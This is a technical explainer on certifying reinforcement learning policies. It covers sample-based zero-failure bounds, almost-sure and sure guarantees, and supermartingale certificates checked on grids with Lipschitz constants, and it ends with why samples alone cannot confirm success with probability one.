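# Sample-based and almost-sure guarantees for reinforcement learning policies certified on finitely many training tasks

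## Background: policies, tasks and what a guarantee can say

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act in an environment by trying actions, receiving rewards or penalties, and adjusting its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. Training produces a policy that did well on the runs and tasks that training happened to contain. Anyone who wants to use the policy to control a vehicle or a machine also needs to know how often it will fail, whether it always fails from some particular starting position, and how it will do on a task that training left out. Test runs support statistical answers to these questions, while a mathematical proof supports answers about every case that its assumptions cover. Both are called "guarantees", although what they establish can differ a great deal.

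### A car, an obstacle and a goal

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For a car that has to drive past an obstacle to a goal, a state records the car's position, heading and speed, an action sets the steering and throttle, and P gives the probabilities of the car's next position, heading and speed. If the wheels can slip, the same action in the same state may have several outcomes; otherwise, each state-action pair has exactly one successor and the MDP is deterministic.

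Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … that can in principle continue forever. The first state is drawn from a starting distribution η. Suppose the car starts at a position across the width of the road, which runs from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely. The support of η is the set of states for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability under η. When there are finitely many states, these are the states with positive probability, as in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026). On a continuous road, no single point has positive probability, but every point from 0 to 1 is in the support.

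*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) defines a reach-avoid task by a set of goal states G, a starting distribution η and a set of unsafe states. A trajectory satisfies the task if it enters G at some step T and no state up to step T is unsafe. A reachability task has no unsafe states, so a trajectory only has to enter G. The paper also assumes that a trajectory can never leave an unsafe state.

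### What a finite run can settle

A test covers only a finite part of an infinite trajectory. A finite run can confirm that the car reached the goal, because nothing the car does afterwards changes that. It can't show that the car will never arrive, unless something else is known about the environment, such as that crashes are final, because a car that has circled for an hour may still arrive in the next minute. A single collision is enough to refute permanent safety, but no finite run can confirm it, because the car may collide after the recording stops.

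Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a safety property as one where every violation appears in some finite beginning of the trajectory that no continuation can undo, and a co-safety property as one where every success appears in such a beginning. A program that watches a run can therefore report only "violated" or "inconclusive" for a safety property, and only "satisfied" or "inconclusive" for a co-safety property, as *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) points out. For some other requirements, such as that the car keep returning to the goal forever, no finite run can establish either satisfaction or violation.

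In a reach-avoid task where a crash is final, a test run has three possible outcomes: the car arrives unharmed (success), it crashes first (failure), or it is still driving when the test stops. Counting the unfinished runs as failures can only understate the success probability, so a lower bound computed from that count remains valid for runs without a time limit. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) requires this of every performance measure it certifies for endless runs: the value computed from a finite beginning must never exceed the value of the whole run. Permanent safety does not meet this condition, because a car that drives a thousand steps without a collision may still crash later. Counting such runs as safe measures safety only over those thousand steps and may overstate it for the whole run.

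### From clean runs to every possible run

Let p(s) be the probability that a run from the starting state s satisfies the task, and let the risk r be the probability that a run fails when its starting state is drawn from η. The possible claims about a policy on one task are ranked by strength, with the weakest at the top.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Observed success | These n runs succeeded | n successes in n runs |
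| Sample-based guarantee | With confidence 1 − δ, a new run fails with probability at most ε | Pr(r ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, over the draw of the data |
| Almost-sure guarantee | A run succeeds with probability one under the starting distribution | r = 0 |
| All-states guarantee | A run succeeds with probability one from every permitted start | p(s) = 1 for every s in the support |
| Sure guarantee | Every possible run succeeds | no trajectory that the policy and P allow from a permitted start fails |

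A sure guarantee implies an all-states guarantee, which implies an almost-sure guarantee, which implies r ≤ ε for every ε. None of the converse implications holds.

**The zero-failure bound.** Going from observed success to a sample-based guarantee takes one line of algebra and one large assumption. The assumption is that the n runs are an i.i.d. sample, meaning independent draws from one and the same distribution. If the true risk is r, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − r)^n, and this number shrinks as r grows. Let ε be the risk at which it equals δ:

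(1 − ε)^n = δ, hence ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

A policy with a risk above ε would succeed in all n runs with probability less than δ. So if a tester fixes n in advance and claims that the risk is at most ε only when every run succeeds, the probability of making a false claim is at most δ for any policy. The confidence applies to this procedure and is not the probability that the tested policy is good, which would depend on how common good policies were to begin with.

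With n = 300 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.99%. With fewer trials it is much looser: *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, puts it at 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. For large n the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence, so halving the bound takes twice as many runs. Bounding the failure probability at one in a billion takes roughly three billion clean runs, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates. No finite n brings the bound to zero, because ε = 0 would require δ = 1, which means zero confidence. A policy that fails once in a million runs has a 99.97% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials and warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless when few patients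 took it and none had an adverse event.

The formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also allows for failed runs. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply the bound in *CORE-RL* to policies that a buyer can test but not inspect. Certifying a risk of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

The i.i.d. assumption is easy to break. To keep episodes independent, GS and colleagues reset their simulator before each one and draw a new start and new noise. Robot trials in a laboratory may share a set-up, an operator or a long stretch of continuous operation, as *Physical AI* notes, and fifty such trials can carry less information than fifty independent ones. Training runs can't be used to compute the bound either, because it requires a policy fixed before testing, and training adjusted the policy to those runs.

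The guarantee also covers only the distribution from which the test samples were drawn. In one experiment, GS and colleagues ran a policy for a simulated walking robot through 10,000 episodes without added noise. It failed in 0.81% of them, which gave an upper bound of 1.04% on its failure rate. With modest random noise on the robot's observations, the same policy failed in 92% of episodes. This didn't contradict the bound, which was correct but applied only to episodes without noise.

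Now suppose the obstacle is in the middle of the road, at 0.5. The policy swerves left from any position below 0.5, swerves right from any position above it, and drives straight ahead from exactly 0.5. If both swerves clear the obstacle, the car succeeds from every start except 0.5. A uniform draw from [0, 1] lands on 0.5 with probability zero, so the risk is zero and the almost-sure guarantee is true. The all-states guarantee is false, because 0.5 lies in the support (every interval around it has positive probability) and the car crashes every time it starts there. With probability one, random testing will never find this failure, but anyone who starts the car at 0.5 will see it immediately.

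This gap cannot arise when η has only finitely many possible starts, because each has positive probability and a failure from any one adds to the risk. The starts that an "almost surely" claim covers depend on the definition used. Gaba defines almost-sure success from one given starting state, whereas *The Complexity of Synchronizing Markov Decision Processes* (2016) defines it relative to a starting distribution.

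A smoothness assumption can rule out isolated failures. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. A value measured at one point therefore bounds the values at nearby points, and a smaller L gives a tighter bound.

The swerving car has no such constant, because two starts on either side of 0.5, however close together, end up on opposite sides of the obstacle. Suppose instead that the car's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle changes by at most five times the change in its start (L = 5), and that the obstacle extends 0.1 to either side of its centre. If a start of 0.5 leads to the obstacle's centre, every start within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of it also leads to a crash. These make up 4% of all starts, and the probability that 300 random runs miss all of them is about five in a million.

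**Runs that are possible but have probability zero.** An all-states guarantee can differ from a sure one when chance affects the run. Suppose the car stands on ice, and at each step its wheels grip with probability 1/2 and otherwise spin. It is still stuck after k steps with probability (1/2)^k, which tends to zero, so with probability one it eventually gets away. Yet a trajectory on which the wheels spin forever is possible, since each of its steps has positive probability. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (Sproston, 2026) has a similar example, in which a transition leads onward half the time and back to its origin the other half. Sproston defines sure satisfaction as all behaviours having the required property. Gaba observes that this amounts to ignoring the probabilities and treating the environment as an adversary. That requirement is too strict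 for a car on ice. In a deterministic MDP with a deterministic policy, there is only one trajectory from each start, so the all-states and sure guarantees coincide.

### The second quantifier: which tasks?

Everything so far concerned one task, with one starting distribution, one goal and one obstacle. A claim about generalization also has to state which tasks it covers, and any claim in the table can be made about any range of tasks. The narrowest range is the list of training tasks. A proof that the car succeeds from every start on each of five training tasks is a strong result, but it implies nothing about a sixth task.

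A wider claim concerns a new task. Schnitzer and colleagues treat each task as a whole environment drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and they test a policy on a sample of these tasks. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy reaches a required performance B on a new task with probability at least 1 − ε. The parameter ε bounds the probability that a new task is too hard for the policy to reach B. B can itself be a success probability, so a policy can satisfy the guarantee with B = 0.9 and still fail one run in ten on every task.

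The widest claim covers every task in a family. Subramanian and colleagues study inductive task families, in which a fixed update turns each task into the next by changing the start, the goal or both. In their car example, the start and the goal both move one unit left with each task. The unsafe states stay the same throughout the family, so the way past the obstacle can change. The first five tasks of such a sequence are not a random sample of it. An infinite sequence has no uniform distribution, so somebody must choose a distribution before making a statistical claim about "a new task from the family". A claim about every task requires an argument that connects each task with the next.

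### Certificates

Sampling can establish only a sample-based guarantee. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) point out in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that even a finite MDP may have infinitely many executions of unbounded length, and success on the sampled ones cannot rule out one that never reaches the goal. The alternative is a certificate, which is a function on states that must satisfy certain properties. If those properties hold wherever the proof requires them, they prove that the policy meets its specification.

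For a car that never slips, a simple certificate for reaching the goal is a function V that is never negative and falls by at least c > 0 at every step until the car arrives. If V is 12 at the start and c is 0.5, the car arrives within 24 steps, because after that V would have to be negative. The certificate can be verified without simulating the drive, by checking a one-step condition at each state outside the goal. If the car's motion is partly random, V has to fall only on average and is called a ranking supermartingale. Other certificates prove weaker claims. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) uses one to prove that a policy completes a reach-avoid task with at least a chosen probability below one. Such a proof bounds the risk by some ε and needs no δ, because it does not depend on a random sample.

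The scope of the conclusion depends on where the conditions hold. If V falls at every state outside the goal, the car arrives from every start. If we have checked this only along five recorded drives, as with a certificate fitted to demonstrations, the same argument proves only that those five drives reached the goal.

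## Known model: proving success from every state

Checking a certificate's one-step conditions at every state, rather than only along recorded drives, requires a model of the environment. The model can be either the transition function P or an equation of motion together with its noise distribution. If the conditions hold at every state, a short argument shows that the policy succeeds with probability one.

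### The theorem and its proof

Fix a policy, let G be the set of goal states, and write E[V(s′) | s] for the expected value of V one step after state s. A function V is a ranking supermartingale if there is a margin c > 0 such that

- V(s) ≥ 0 at every state s, and
- E[V(s′) | s] ≤ V(s) − c at every state s outside G.

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. In a ranking supermartingale, the expected value must also fall by at least the fixed margin. Programming-language researchers devised them to prove that randomised programs terminate, and *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to control policies.

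**Theorem.** Let T be the step at which a run from s₀ first enters G, with T = ∞ if it never does. If V is a ranking supermartingale with margin c, then E[T] ≤ V(s₀)/c, and the run reaches G with probability one.

**Proof.** Follow V along the run and freeze it on arrival: let Xₜ = V(sₜ) as long as t < T, and Xₜ = V(s_T) from then on. Before arrival, X falls by at least c per step in expectation. After arrival it stays where it is. Averaged over all runs, this gives

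E[Xₜ₊₁] ≤ E[Xₜ] − c·Pr(T > t).

Applying the inequality n times, starting from X₀ = V(s₀), gives

E[Xₙ] ≤ V(s₀) − c·[Pr(T > 0) + Pr(T > 1) + … + Pr(T > n − 1)].

The left side can't be negative, because V is never negative. The sum in brackets is therefore at most V(s₀)/c, however large n is. Continued forever, that sum equals E[T], since a run that arrives at step 7 counts once in each of the seven terms from t = 0 to t = 6. This proves E[T] ≤ V(s₀)/c. If runs failed to arrive with some probability q > 0, every term would be at least q and the sum would be infinite. So q = 0. ∎

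Suppose the car on ice is now 12 car lengths from its goal and moves forward one length whenever its wheels grip, which happens with probability 1/2 at each step. Let V be the remaining distance. V falls by 1/2 per step on average, so the theorem bounds the expected arrival time by 12/0.5 = 24 steps. This bounds only the average, and a single run can take much longer, whereas on a dry road the same two numbers guaranteed arrival within 24 steps.

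The theorem also limits how often that happens. By Markov's inequality, Pr(T ≥ t) ≤ V(s₀)/(c·t), so the car is still on its way after 240 steps with probability at most 10%. A sharper bound applies if V never changes by more than some b in one step. The argument of Lechner and colleagues then gives

Pr(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(c·V(s₀)/(b + c)²) · exp(−t·c²/(2(b + c)²)),

which shrinks exponentially with t. For the car b is 1, and the bound at 240 steps is about 2 in 100,000.

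### What the probability-one claim requires

**A set that the run never leaves.** The proof uses the expected drop at each state the run reaches, so the conditions must hold throughout some set I that the run starts in and cannot leave. If I contains every permitted start, the result is an all-states guarantee. The guarantee is only almost-sure if I has probability one under the starting distribution η but may not contain every permitted start, since there may be exceptional starts, such as the middle of the road, that it does not cover. Lechner and colleagues take I to be the whole state space and assume in their model that no step leads out of it.

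*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives an example of what goes wrong when the process can escape. A random walk on the whole numbers starts at 10 and stops if it reaches its goal, 0. Everywhere else it moves up with probability 0.51 and down with probability 0.49. On the states from 1 to 49, the function 50 − x falls by 0.02 per step in expectation because the walk drifts upwards, away from the goal. The ranking argument proves only that the walk eventually leaves this range, through 0 or 50. The walk's true probability of ever reaching 0 is (49/51)¹⁰, about 0.67. The paper certifies a success probability of about 0.62 by adding a second function that bounds the probability of escaping through 50.

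V must be nonnegative because a function with no lower bound can keep decreasing without the system ever reaching its goal. For example, if a car drives one metre further from its goal at every step and V is minus its distance from the goal, V falls by one at every step but the car never arrives. Any finite lower bound is enough to rule this out, since adding a constant to V can make it nonnegative without changing how much it falls at each step. A continuous function on a closed and bounded state space always has a lower bound, so the requirement adds no further restriction there.

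V must fall by at least some fixed positive amount at every state outside the goal, because a fall of any size is not enough. For example, suppose a system follows the deterministic rule x → (1 + x)/2 from x = 2, and the goal is x ≤ 1. After t steps x is 1 + 2⁻ᵗ, so the system never reaches the goal. Yet V(x) = x is positive and falls at every step, by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and these drops never add up to more than 1. No other choice of V would work either, because a ranking supermartingale for this system would prove that it reaches the goal.

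V does show that x gets arbitrarily close to 1. Control theorists use Lyapunov functions for this kind of conclusion. These functions must decrease everywhere outside the target, but not by a fixed minimum amount. Widening the goal slightly restores that minimum. If the goal is x ≤ 1.01, every step from outside it lowers x by more than 0.005, so V(x) = x − 1 bounds the arrival time by 1/0.005 = 200 steps, though the run needs only seven. Lechner and colleagues therefore assume that the target region has an interior, which rules out a single point.

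The drop condition contains an expectation over next states, and proving the condition requires a guaranteed upper bound on that expectation. Averaging V over sampled next states gives only a statistical bound. Lechner and colleagues instead divide the range of the noise into cells and use interval arithmetic (calculation with ranges in place of single numbers) to bound the largest value V can take after noise from each cell. They then average these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. For example, if V is at most 3 after noise from one of two equally likely cells and at most 5 after noise from the other, its expectation is at most 4. On 100 random states of a simulated pendulum, the bounds were close to averages over 1,000 sampled next states, even with a modest number of cells.

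The theorem then holds for the model. If a real car brakes less well than the equation of motion assumes, the expected drop on the road may be smaller than the computed one, or absent, and the proof does not apply to that car.

These requirements are sufficient for success with probability one, but not necessary. *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin. The gambler eventually falls into debt with probability one, but the expected time until then is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would imply a finite expected time, so none exists here. Failing to find one therefore doesn't show that a policy fails. For chains with countably many states, the paper constructs certificates that exist whenever the property holds with probability one.

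### From a finite grid to every state

On a continuous state space, the drop condition has to hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. If the policy and the certificate are neural networks, there is usually no way to prove the condition for the rest by algebra. Lechner and colleagues check a slightly stricter condition on a grid and use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between.

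A grid has mesh τ if every state outside the goal lies within distance τ of some grid point, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. At each grid point x̃ the verifier, the part of their program that does the checking, tests whether

E[V(x̃′) | x̃] < V(x̃) − τ·K, where K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_π and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the policy and the dynamics f, which map a state, an action and a noise value to the next state. For a neural network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds gives a valid constant. The constant for the dynamics has to come from the model.

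The number K adds up everything that can change between a grid point x̃ and a state x at most τ away:

1. V(x) may be lower than V(x̃), by at most τ·L_V.
2. The policy's action may differ by at most τ·L_π, so state and action together differ by at most τ·(1 + L_π).
3. For the same noise, the next state may therefore differ by at most τ·L_f·(1 + L_π), and the value of V there by at most τ·L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π).

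The expected drop at x is smaller than the drop at x̃ by at most τ·K, the sum of the worst-case changes in V. So if the drop at every grid point exceeds τ·K, V falls in expectation at every state outside the goal. Because the grid is finite, there is a smallest excess over τ·K, which serves as the uniform margin c.

As an example, let x, between −1 and 1, be a car's sideways position relative to the centre of its lane, and let the goal be |x| ≤ 0.2. The policy π(x) = −0.5x moves the car halfway back to the centre. The next state is x + π(x) + ω, where ω is noise between −0.1 and 0.1 with mean zero. After one step the car is at most 0.6 from the centre, so it stays within the range. One candidate for V is V(x) = |x|. Outside the goal, the noise is too small to carry the car across the centre, so the expected next value of V is 0.5|x|, a drop of 0.5|x|.

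The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so K = 1·(1·1.5 + 1) = 2.5. The grid points are 0.20, 0.22, …, 1.00 and their negatives, 82 in all. Every state outside the goal is then within τ = 0.01 of a grid point, and τ·K = 0.025. The smallest drop on the grid is 0.1, at ±0.20, which exceeds 0.025, so the check succeeds with c = 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075. From x = 1 the car reaches the goal with probability one, in at most 1/0.075 ≈ 13.3 steps on average. With a grid five times coarser, τ·K would be 0.125 and the check would fail at 0.20 even though V is a valid certificate, so a failed check may only mean that the grid is too coarse.

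Without the Lipschitz constants, the 82 comparisons would prove nothing about the states between grid points. Suppose a policy agrees with this one at every grid point but doesn't steer at all at x = 0.51. V doesn't fall there, yet its drops at all 82 grid points are unchanged. The check still fails because the policy's Lipschitz constant is too large. The action changes from −0.25 at x = 0.50 to zero at x = 0.51, so L_π is at least 25, K is at least 27 and τ·K is at least 0.27, which is more than the drop of 0.25 at x = 0.50.

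*Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. A linear program can find a function by imposing the conditions at grid points, but that function is "a candidate rather than a certificate" until a verifier has checked the conditions between those points. According to the paper, if the dynamics, the sets and the certificate are all polynomial, sum-of-squares programming (an algebraic method for proving that polynomials are nonnegative) can impose the conditions exactly, without a grid.

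Lechner and colleagues alternate between training V, a neural network, and checking it with the verifier. Training uses sampled next states and penalises large Lipschitz constants because they would require a finer grid. When the verifier finds a grid point that violates the condition, the program draws more samples there and trains V again. The sampling does not weaken the guarantee, because the program accepts V only after it passes the full check. If time runs out first, the program returns "unknown".

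They tested the method on two systems with random noise and two state variables each: a linear system with limited control inputs, and a pendulum that the policy must balance upright. The linear system took four rounds and 559 seconds with a mesh of 0.002. The pendulum took two rounds and 176 seconds with a mesh of 0.01. In both cases the method proved that the policy brings the system into the target region with probability one from every state in the region considered.

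The grid makes it hard to go far beyond two dimensions, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. In m dimensions, the middle of a grid cell with sides h is at distance m·h/2 from the nearest corner, so a mesh of τ requires h = 2τ/m. A state space with sides of length 1 and τ = 0.01 then needs about 50 grid points in one dimension, 10,000 in two, 3.4 million in three and 1.6 billion in four. The verifier also has to bound an expectation at each point. The authors name this growth as a limiting factor and suggest using finer cells only where the check needs them.

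### Reaching the goal with a chosen probability

Some systems succeed with probability less than one, so the useful claim is a lower bound p on that probability. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes a random walk on the real line that starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a uniformly random amount between −2 and 1. The walk drifts down towards its target, x ≤ 0, but a long series of upward moves can carry it past 100, where it stops for good.

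*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* extends ranking supermartingales to such claims, and to tasks with unsafe states. For a chosen p below one, a reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V that satisfies four conditions:

- V ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V ≤ 1 at every permitted start.
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- V falls in expectation by at least some c > 0 at every state outside the goal where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

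For p = 0.9, V starts at 1 or below and must reach at least 10 before the run can enter an unsafe state. We stop the run when it reaches the goal or when V reaches 10, whichever happens first. The ranking argument shows that one of the two happens with probability one. A standard inequality for nonnegative supermartingales bounds the probability of ever reaching a level λ by the starting value divided by λ, which is at most 1/10 here. So with probability at least 0.9, the run reaches the goal first, without having entered an unsafe state. The bound holds for each permitted start, however likely that start is.

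At p = 1 the level 1/(1 − p) would be infinite, so the method allows p = 1 only for tasks without unsafe states, where the certificate reduces to an ordinary ranking supermartingale. A reach-avoid task with unsafe states can still succeed with probability one, and an ordinary ranking supermartingale proves this if its conditions hold on a set that contains all the starting states, contains no unsafe states, and cannot be left.

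The grid check for the drop condition works as before, and interval arithmetic over whole grid cells verifies the limits on V at the starts and the unsafe states. The paper's three experiments each have two state variables and random noise: a version of the linear system, a version of the pendulum, and a collision-avoidance task in which an agent starts near the left or right edge of a square and has to reach the centre without hitting obstacles at the top and bottom. The algorithm trains the policy and the certificate together, within a three-hour limit. For comparison, the authors trained an ordinary ranking supermartingale without regard to safety, then calculated a probability bound from its values at the unsafe states.

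| Task | Ranking supermartingale, safety added afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | no certificate | 90.4% |

Each figure is the largest success probability that the method could verify, so the true probability may be higher. None is 100%, and a policy certified at 90.4% could still fail in nearly one run in ten.

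A second experiment started from policies given a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the algorithm timed out without finding a certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but nothing for the pendulum. The failures with a fixed policy could mean that the policies were bad or that the search missed certificates for good ones. The two successes show that changing the policy was enough to allow certification in those tasks, while the failure on the pendulum shows that the procedure needs a reasonable starting policy.

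### Value functions as certificates

Training a separate network for the certificate may be unnecessary, because many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a function on states, the value function. For a policy π, the value V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, the value function of a policy that succeeds with probability one yields a certificate.

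In the simplest case the reward is 1 at every step in the goal and 0 elsewhere. The total can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the function

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

is never negative. Outside the goal there is no immediate reward, and a state's value is just the discounted expected value of the next state: V^π(s) = γ·E[V^π(s′) | s]. The value therefore rises in expectation by (1 − γ)·V^π(s)/γ per step, and W falls by the same amount. If the expected time to reach the goal is at most H, then V^π(s) is at least γᴴ, because a run that arrives at step T collects at least γᵀ and the average of γᵀ is never below γ raised to the average of T. This gives the margin in the paper,

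c = (1 − γ)·γᴴ⁻¹.

If the policy also stays in the goal after arriving, it collects the full 1/(1 − γ) from then on, and the margin improves to γᴴ⁻¹. For a car that never slips and is 24 steps from such a goal, with γ = 0.99, W is about 21.4. The first step lowers W by 0.79 and the last by 1.

The theorem assumes a set of states that the process never leaves and that has probability one under the starting distribution. From every state in this set, the policy must reach the goal with probability one, and a single H must bound the expected time to the goal from every state in the set outside it. The bound matters because, without it, W can fall at every step but by amounts that approach zero. This happens in the fair-coin example as the gambler's wealth grows, because a richer gambler goes into debt later and the debt's discounted value is smaller.

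The theorem assumes, among other things, that the policy succeeds with probability one, so it can't be used to prove that it does. It indicates where to look for a certificate if the policy does succeed. The proof of success comes from checking the conditions on W directly. Abate and colleagues stress that a W that passes this check is a valid certificate, however it was obtained and whether or not anyone can confirm the theorem's assumptions.

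The result extends beyond reaching a goal to every requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for properties of endless runs such as "return to b forever and never enter a hole". For many of these requirements, the reward described above has to include states from which the run can never again violate the requirement, and finding those states takes detailed knowledge of how the policy behaves. A second reward design needs only the requirement. It combines rewards and penalties and discounts only the steps that carry one or the other.

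Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a maze of 20 × 20 cells with a slippery floor, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight requirements, they took one policy that satisfies it with probability one and one that does not. They calculated the value functions exactly by solving a system of linear equations, then checked the certificate conditions at every state the policy could reach. All eight satisfying policies passed and the other eight failed. PRISM, an independent program that calculates such probabilities for finite models, confirmed these results, giving 1.0 for every satisfying policy and between 0.02 and 0.83 for the rest. One requirement was to reach a marked region without ever entering a hole. Despite the unsafe states, its satisfying policy received a certificate for success with probability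 one, which the reach-avoid supermartingale could not have provided.

PRISM can already be used to settle the question in a maze this small, so the tests confirm the theorem but do not yet extend what can be verified. The method is intended for large or continuous state spaces, where a learning algorithm estimates the value function from sampled runs and stores it in a neural network. The paper leaves such experiments to future work.

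A value estimate can be very accurate and still fail as a certificate. Suppose γ = 0.99, the policy stays in the goal once it arrives, and some states are 1,000 steps away. Values range up to 100, but the guaranteed drop at the most distant states is only 0.99⁹⁹⁹, about 0.00004. Errors of half that size, in opposite directions at two neighbouring states, can cancel the drop. Such errors hardly affect the choice of actions, but the certificate no longer satisfies its conditions.

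A learned value function is therefore a candidate too, and someone has to check it at every state in the set, either one by one or with a grid and Lipschitz constants. How to repair a value function that fails the check is an open question. The check also requires the transition probabilities, which an algorithm does not have if it has learned only from sampled runs.

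## Unknown model: why samples alone cannot confirm probability one

A tester who has only a simulator or a real machine can choose a state and an action and observe the next state, but cannot see the probability of that step. Akshay and colleagues ask whether such samples are enough to certify a fixed, already trained policy in an environment with finitely many states. As a certificate, they look for a ranking supermartingale, which exists in a finite environment exactly when the policy reaches the goal with probability one from every state. They conclude that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough unless the tester already knows something about the probabilities.

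### A gate that rarely opens

The example has three states. In the simplest version of the example, a car drives from its start to a closed gate and waits. At each step, the gate opens with probability q and the car passes through to the goal. Otherwise, the car stays at the gate. The car reaches the goal with probability one if q is positive and never reaches it if q is zero.

According to Akshay and colleagues, no algorithm can output a correct certificate before the step to the goal has appeared in its data, because until then the data look just like those from a gate that never opens. An algorithm that is to succeed with probability 1 − δ must therefore observe an opening within its k waits with at least that probability:

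1 − (1 − q)^k ≥ 1 − δ, hence k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − q) ≈ ln(1/δ)/q.

At δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3,000 samples for q = 0.001 and about 3 million for q = 0.000001. This is the zero-failure bound solved for the number of samples.

Both environments have three states and one action. A rule that sets the number of samples from the number of states, the number of actions and δ would therefore prescribe the same number for both, and for any such number some smaller q makes it too low. Akshay and colleagues draw two conclusions about rules of this kind:

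- **Learning.** No algorithm can guarantee that it will output a valid certificate with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Verifying.** No algorithm can guarantee that it will decide correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ, whether a given candidate is valid.

### Guessing a certificate

The argument for the first conclusion has a gap, because an algorithm can output a correct certificate without observing the gate open, even though it has to observe an opening to confirm that the certificate is correct. Let V be 2 at the start, 1 at the gate and 0 at the goal. V falls by 1 on the way to the gate. At the gate, its expected next value is (1 − q)·1 + q·0 = 1 − q, so it falls by q in expectation. V is therefore a valid certificate with margin c = q for every q above zero. An algorithm that always outputs this V, without drawing any samples, is correct in every version of the example that has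 a certificate. When q is zero, no output could be correct, so that case can't count against the algorithm.

A verifier can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to distinguish q = 0 from q > 0. Suppose it must accept or reject this V after k waits, with error probability at most δ. If q = 0, V is invalid and the gate never opens, so after k waits without an opening the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − δ. If q > 0, V is valid, but k waits without an opening still occur with probability (1 − q)^k, and the verifier then rejects with the same probability as before. It therefore rejects a valid V with probability at least (1 − q)^k·(1 − δ), which must not exceed δ. For q = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that takes about 2,940 waits, and the number again grows without limit as q approaches 0.

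The first conclusion is still true, and a small change to the example proves it. Suppose the car must pass a red gate and a blue gate, each of which opens with probability q per step. In one environment the red gate leads to the blue gate and the blue gate to the goal. In the other, the order of the gates is reversed. The car reaches the goal with probability one in both. In the first environment V must be higher at the red gate, because the only move from there is to the blue gate and V has to fall on average. In the second, V must be higher at the blue gate for the same reason, so no single V works for both environments.

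Until a gate opens, the two environments produce identical data. Whatever an algorithm outputs at that point, its probabilities of being right in the first environment and in the second add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Since k samples contain no opening with probability at least (1 − q)^k, the algorithm can meet its guarantee only if

½·(1 − q)^k ≤ δ, hence k ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − q).

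At δ = 0.05 this is about 2,300 samples for q = 0.001 and 2.3 million for q = 0.000001. Here guessing doesn't help.

Both limits apply when the number of samples is fixed in advance. In the first example, a single observed opening proves that q is positive, so the car arrives with probability one. The same reasoning works in any finite environment whose states the tester can list completely. Akshay and colleagues show that a policy succeeds with probability one from every state exactly when every state has some path to the goal, whatever the probabilities along it. If the samples contain such a path from every state on the list, the policy succeeds with probability one. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether the unobserved paths are rare or don't exist.

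This certainty comes from the complete list of states as much as from the samples. If the tester knows only the states that have appeared so far, no number of successful runs can rule out that the road by the gate also leads, once in a billion steps, into a ditch that the car never gets out of.

### The same obstacle when learning a policy

The bound for the two gates is the same as an older one for learning policies. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL). They ask for a sample-based, probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, meaning that with confidence 1 − δ, the learned policy's success probability is within ε of the best possible. The guarantee must hold in every finite environment, and the number of samples may grow only polynomially with the number of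 states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ.

They prove that such learning is possible if and only if, for some fixed horizon H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run meets the requirement. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" satisfies this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never hit the obstacle" do not.

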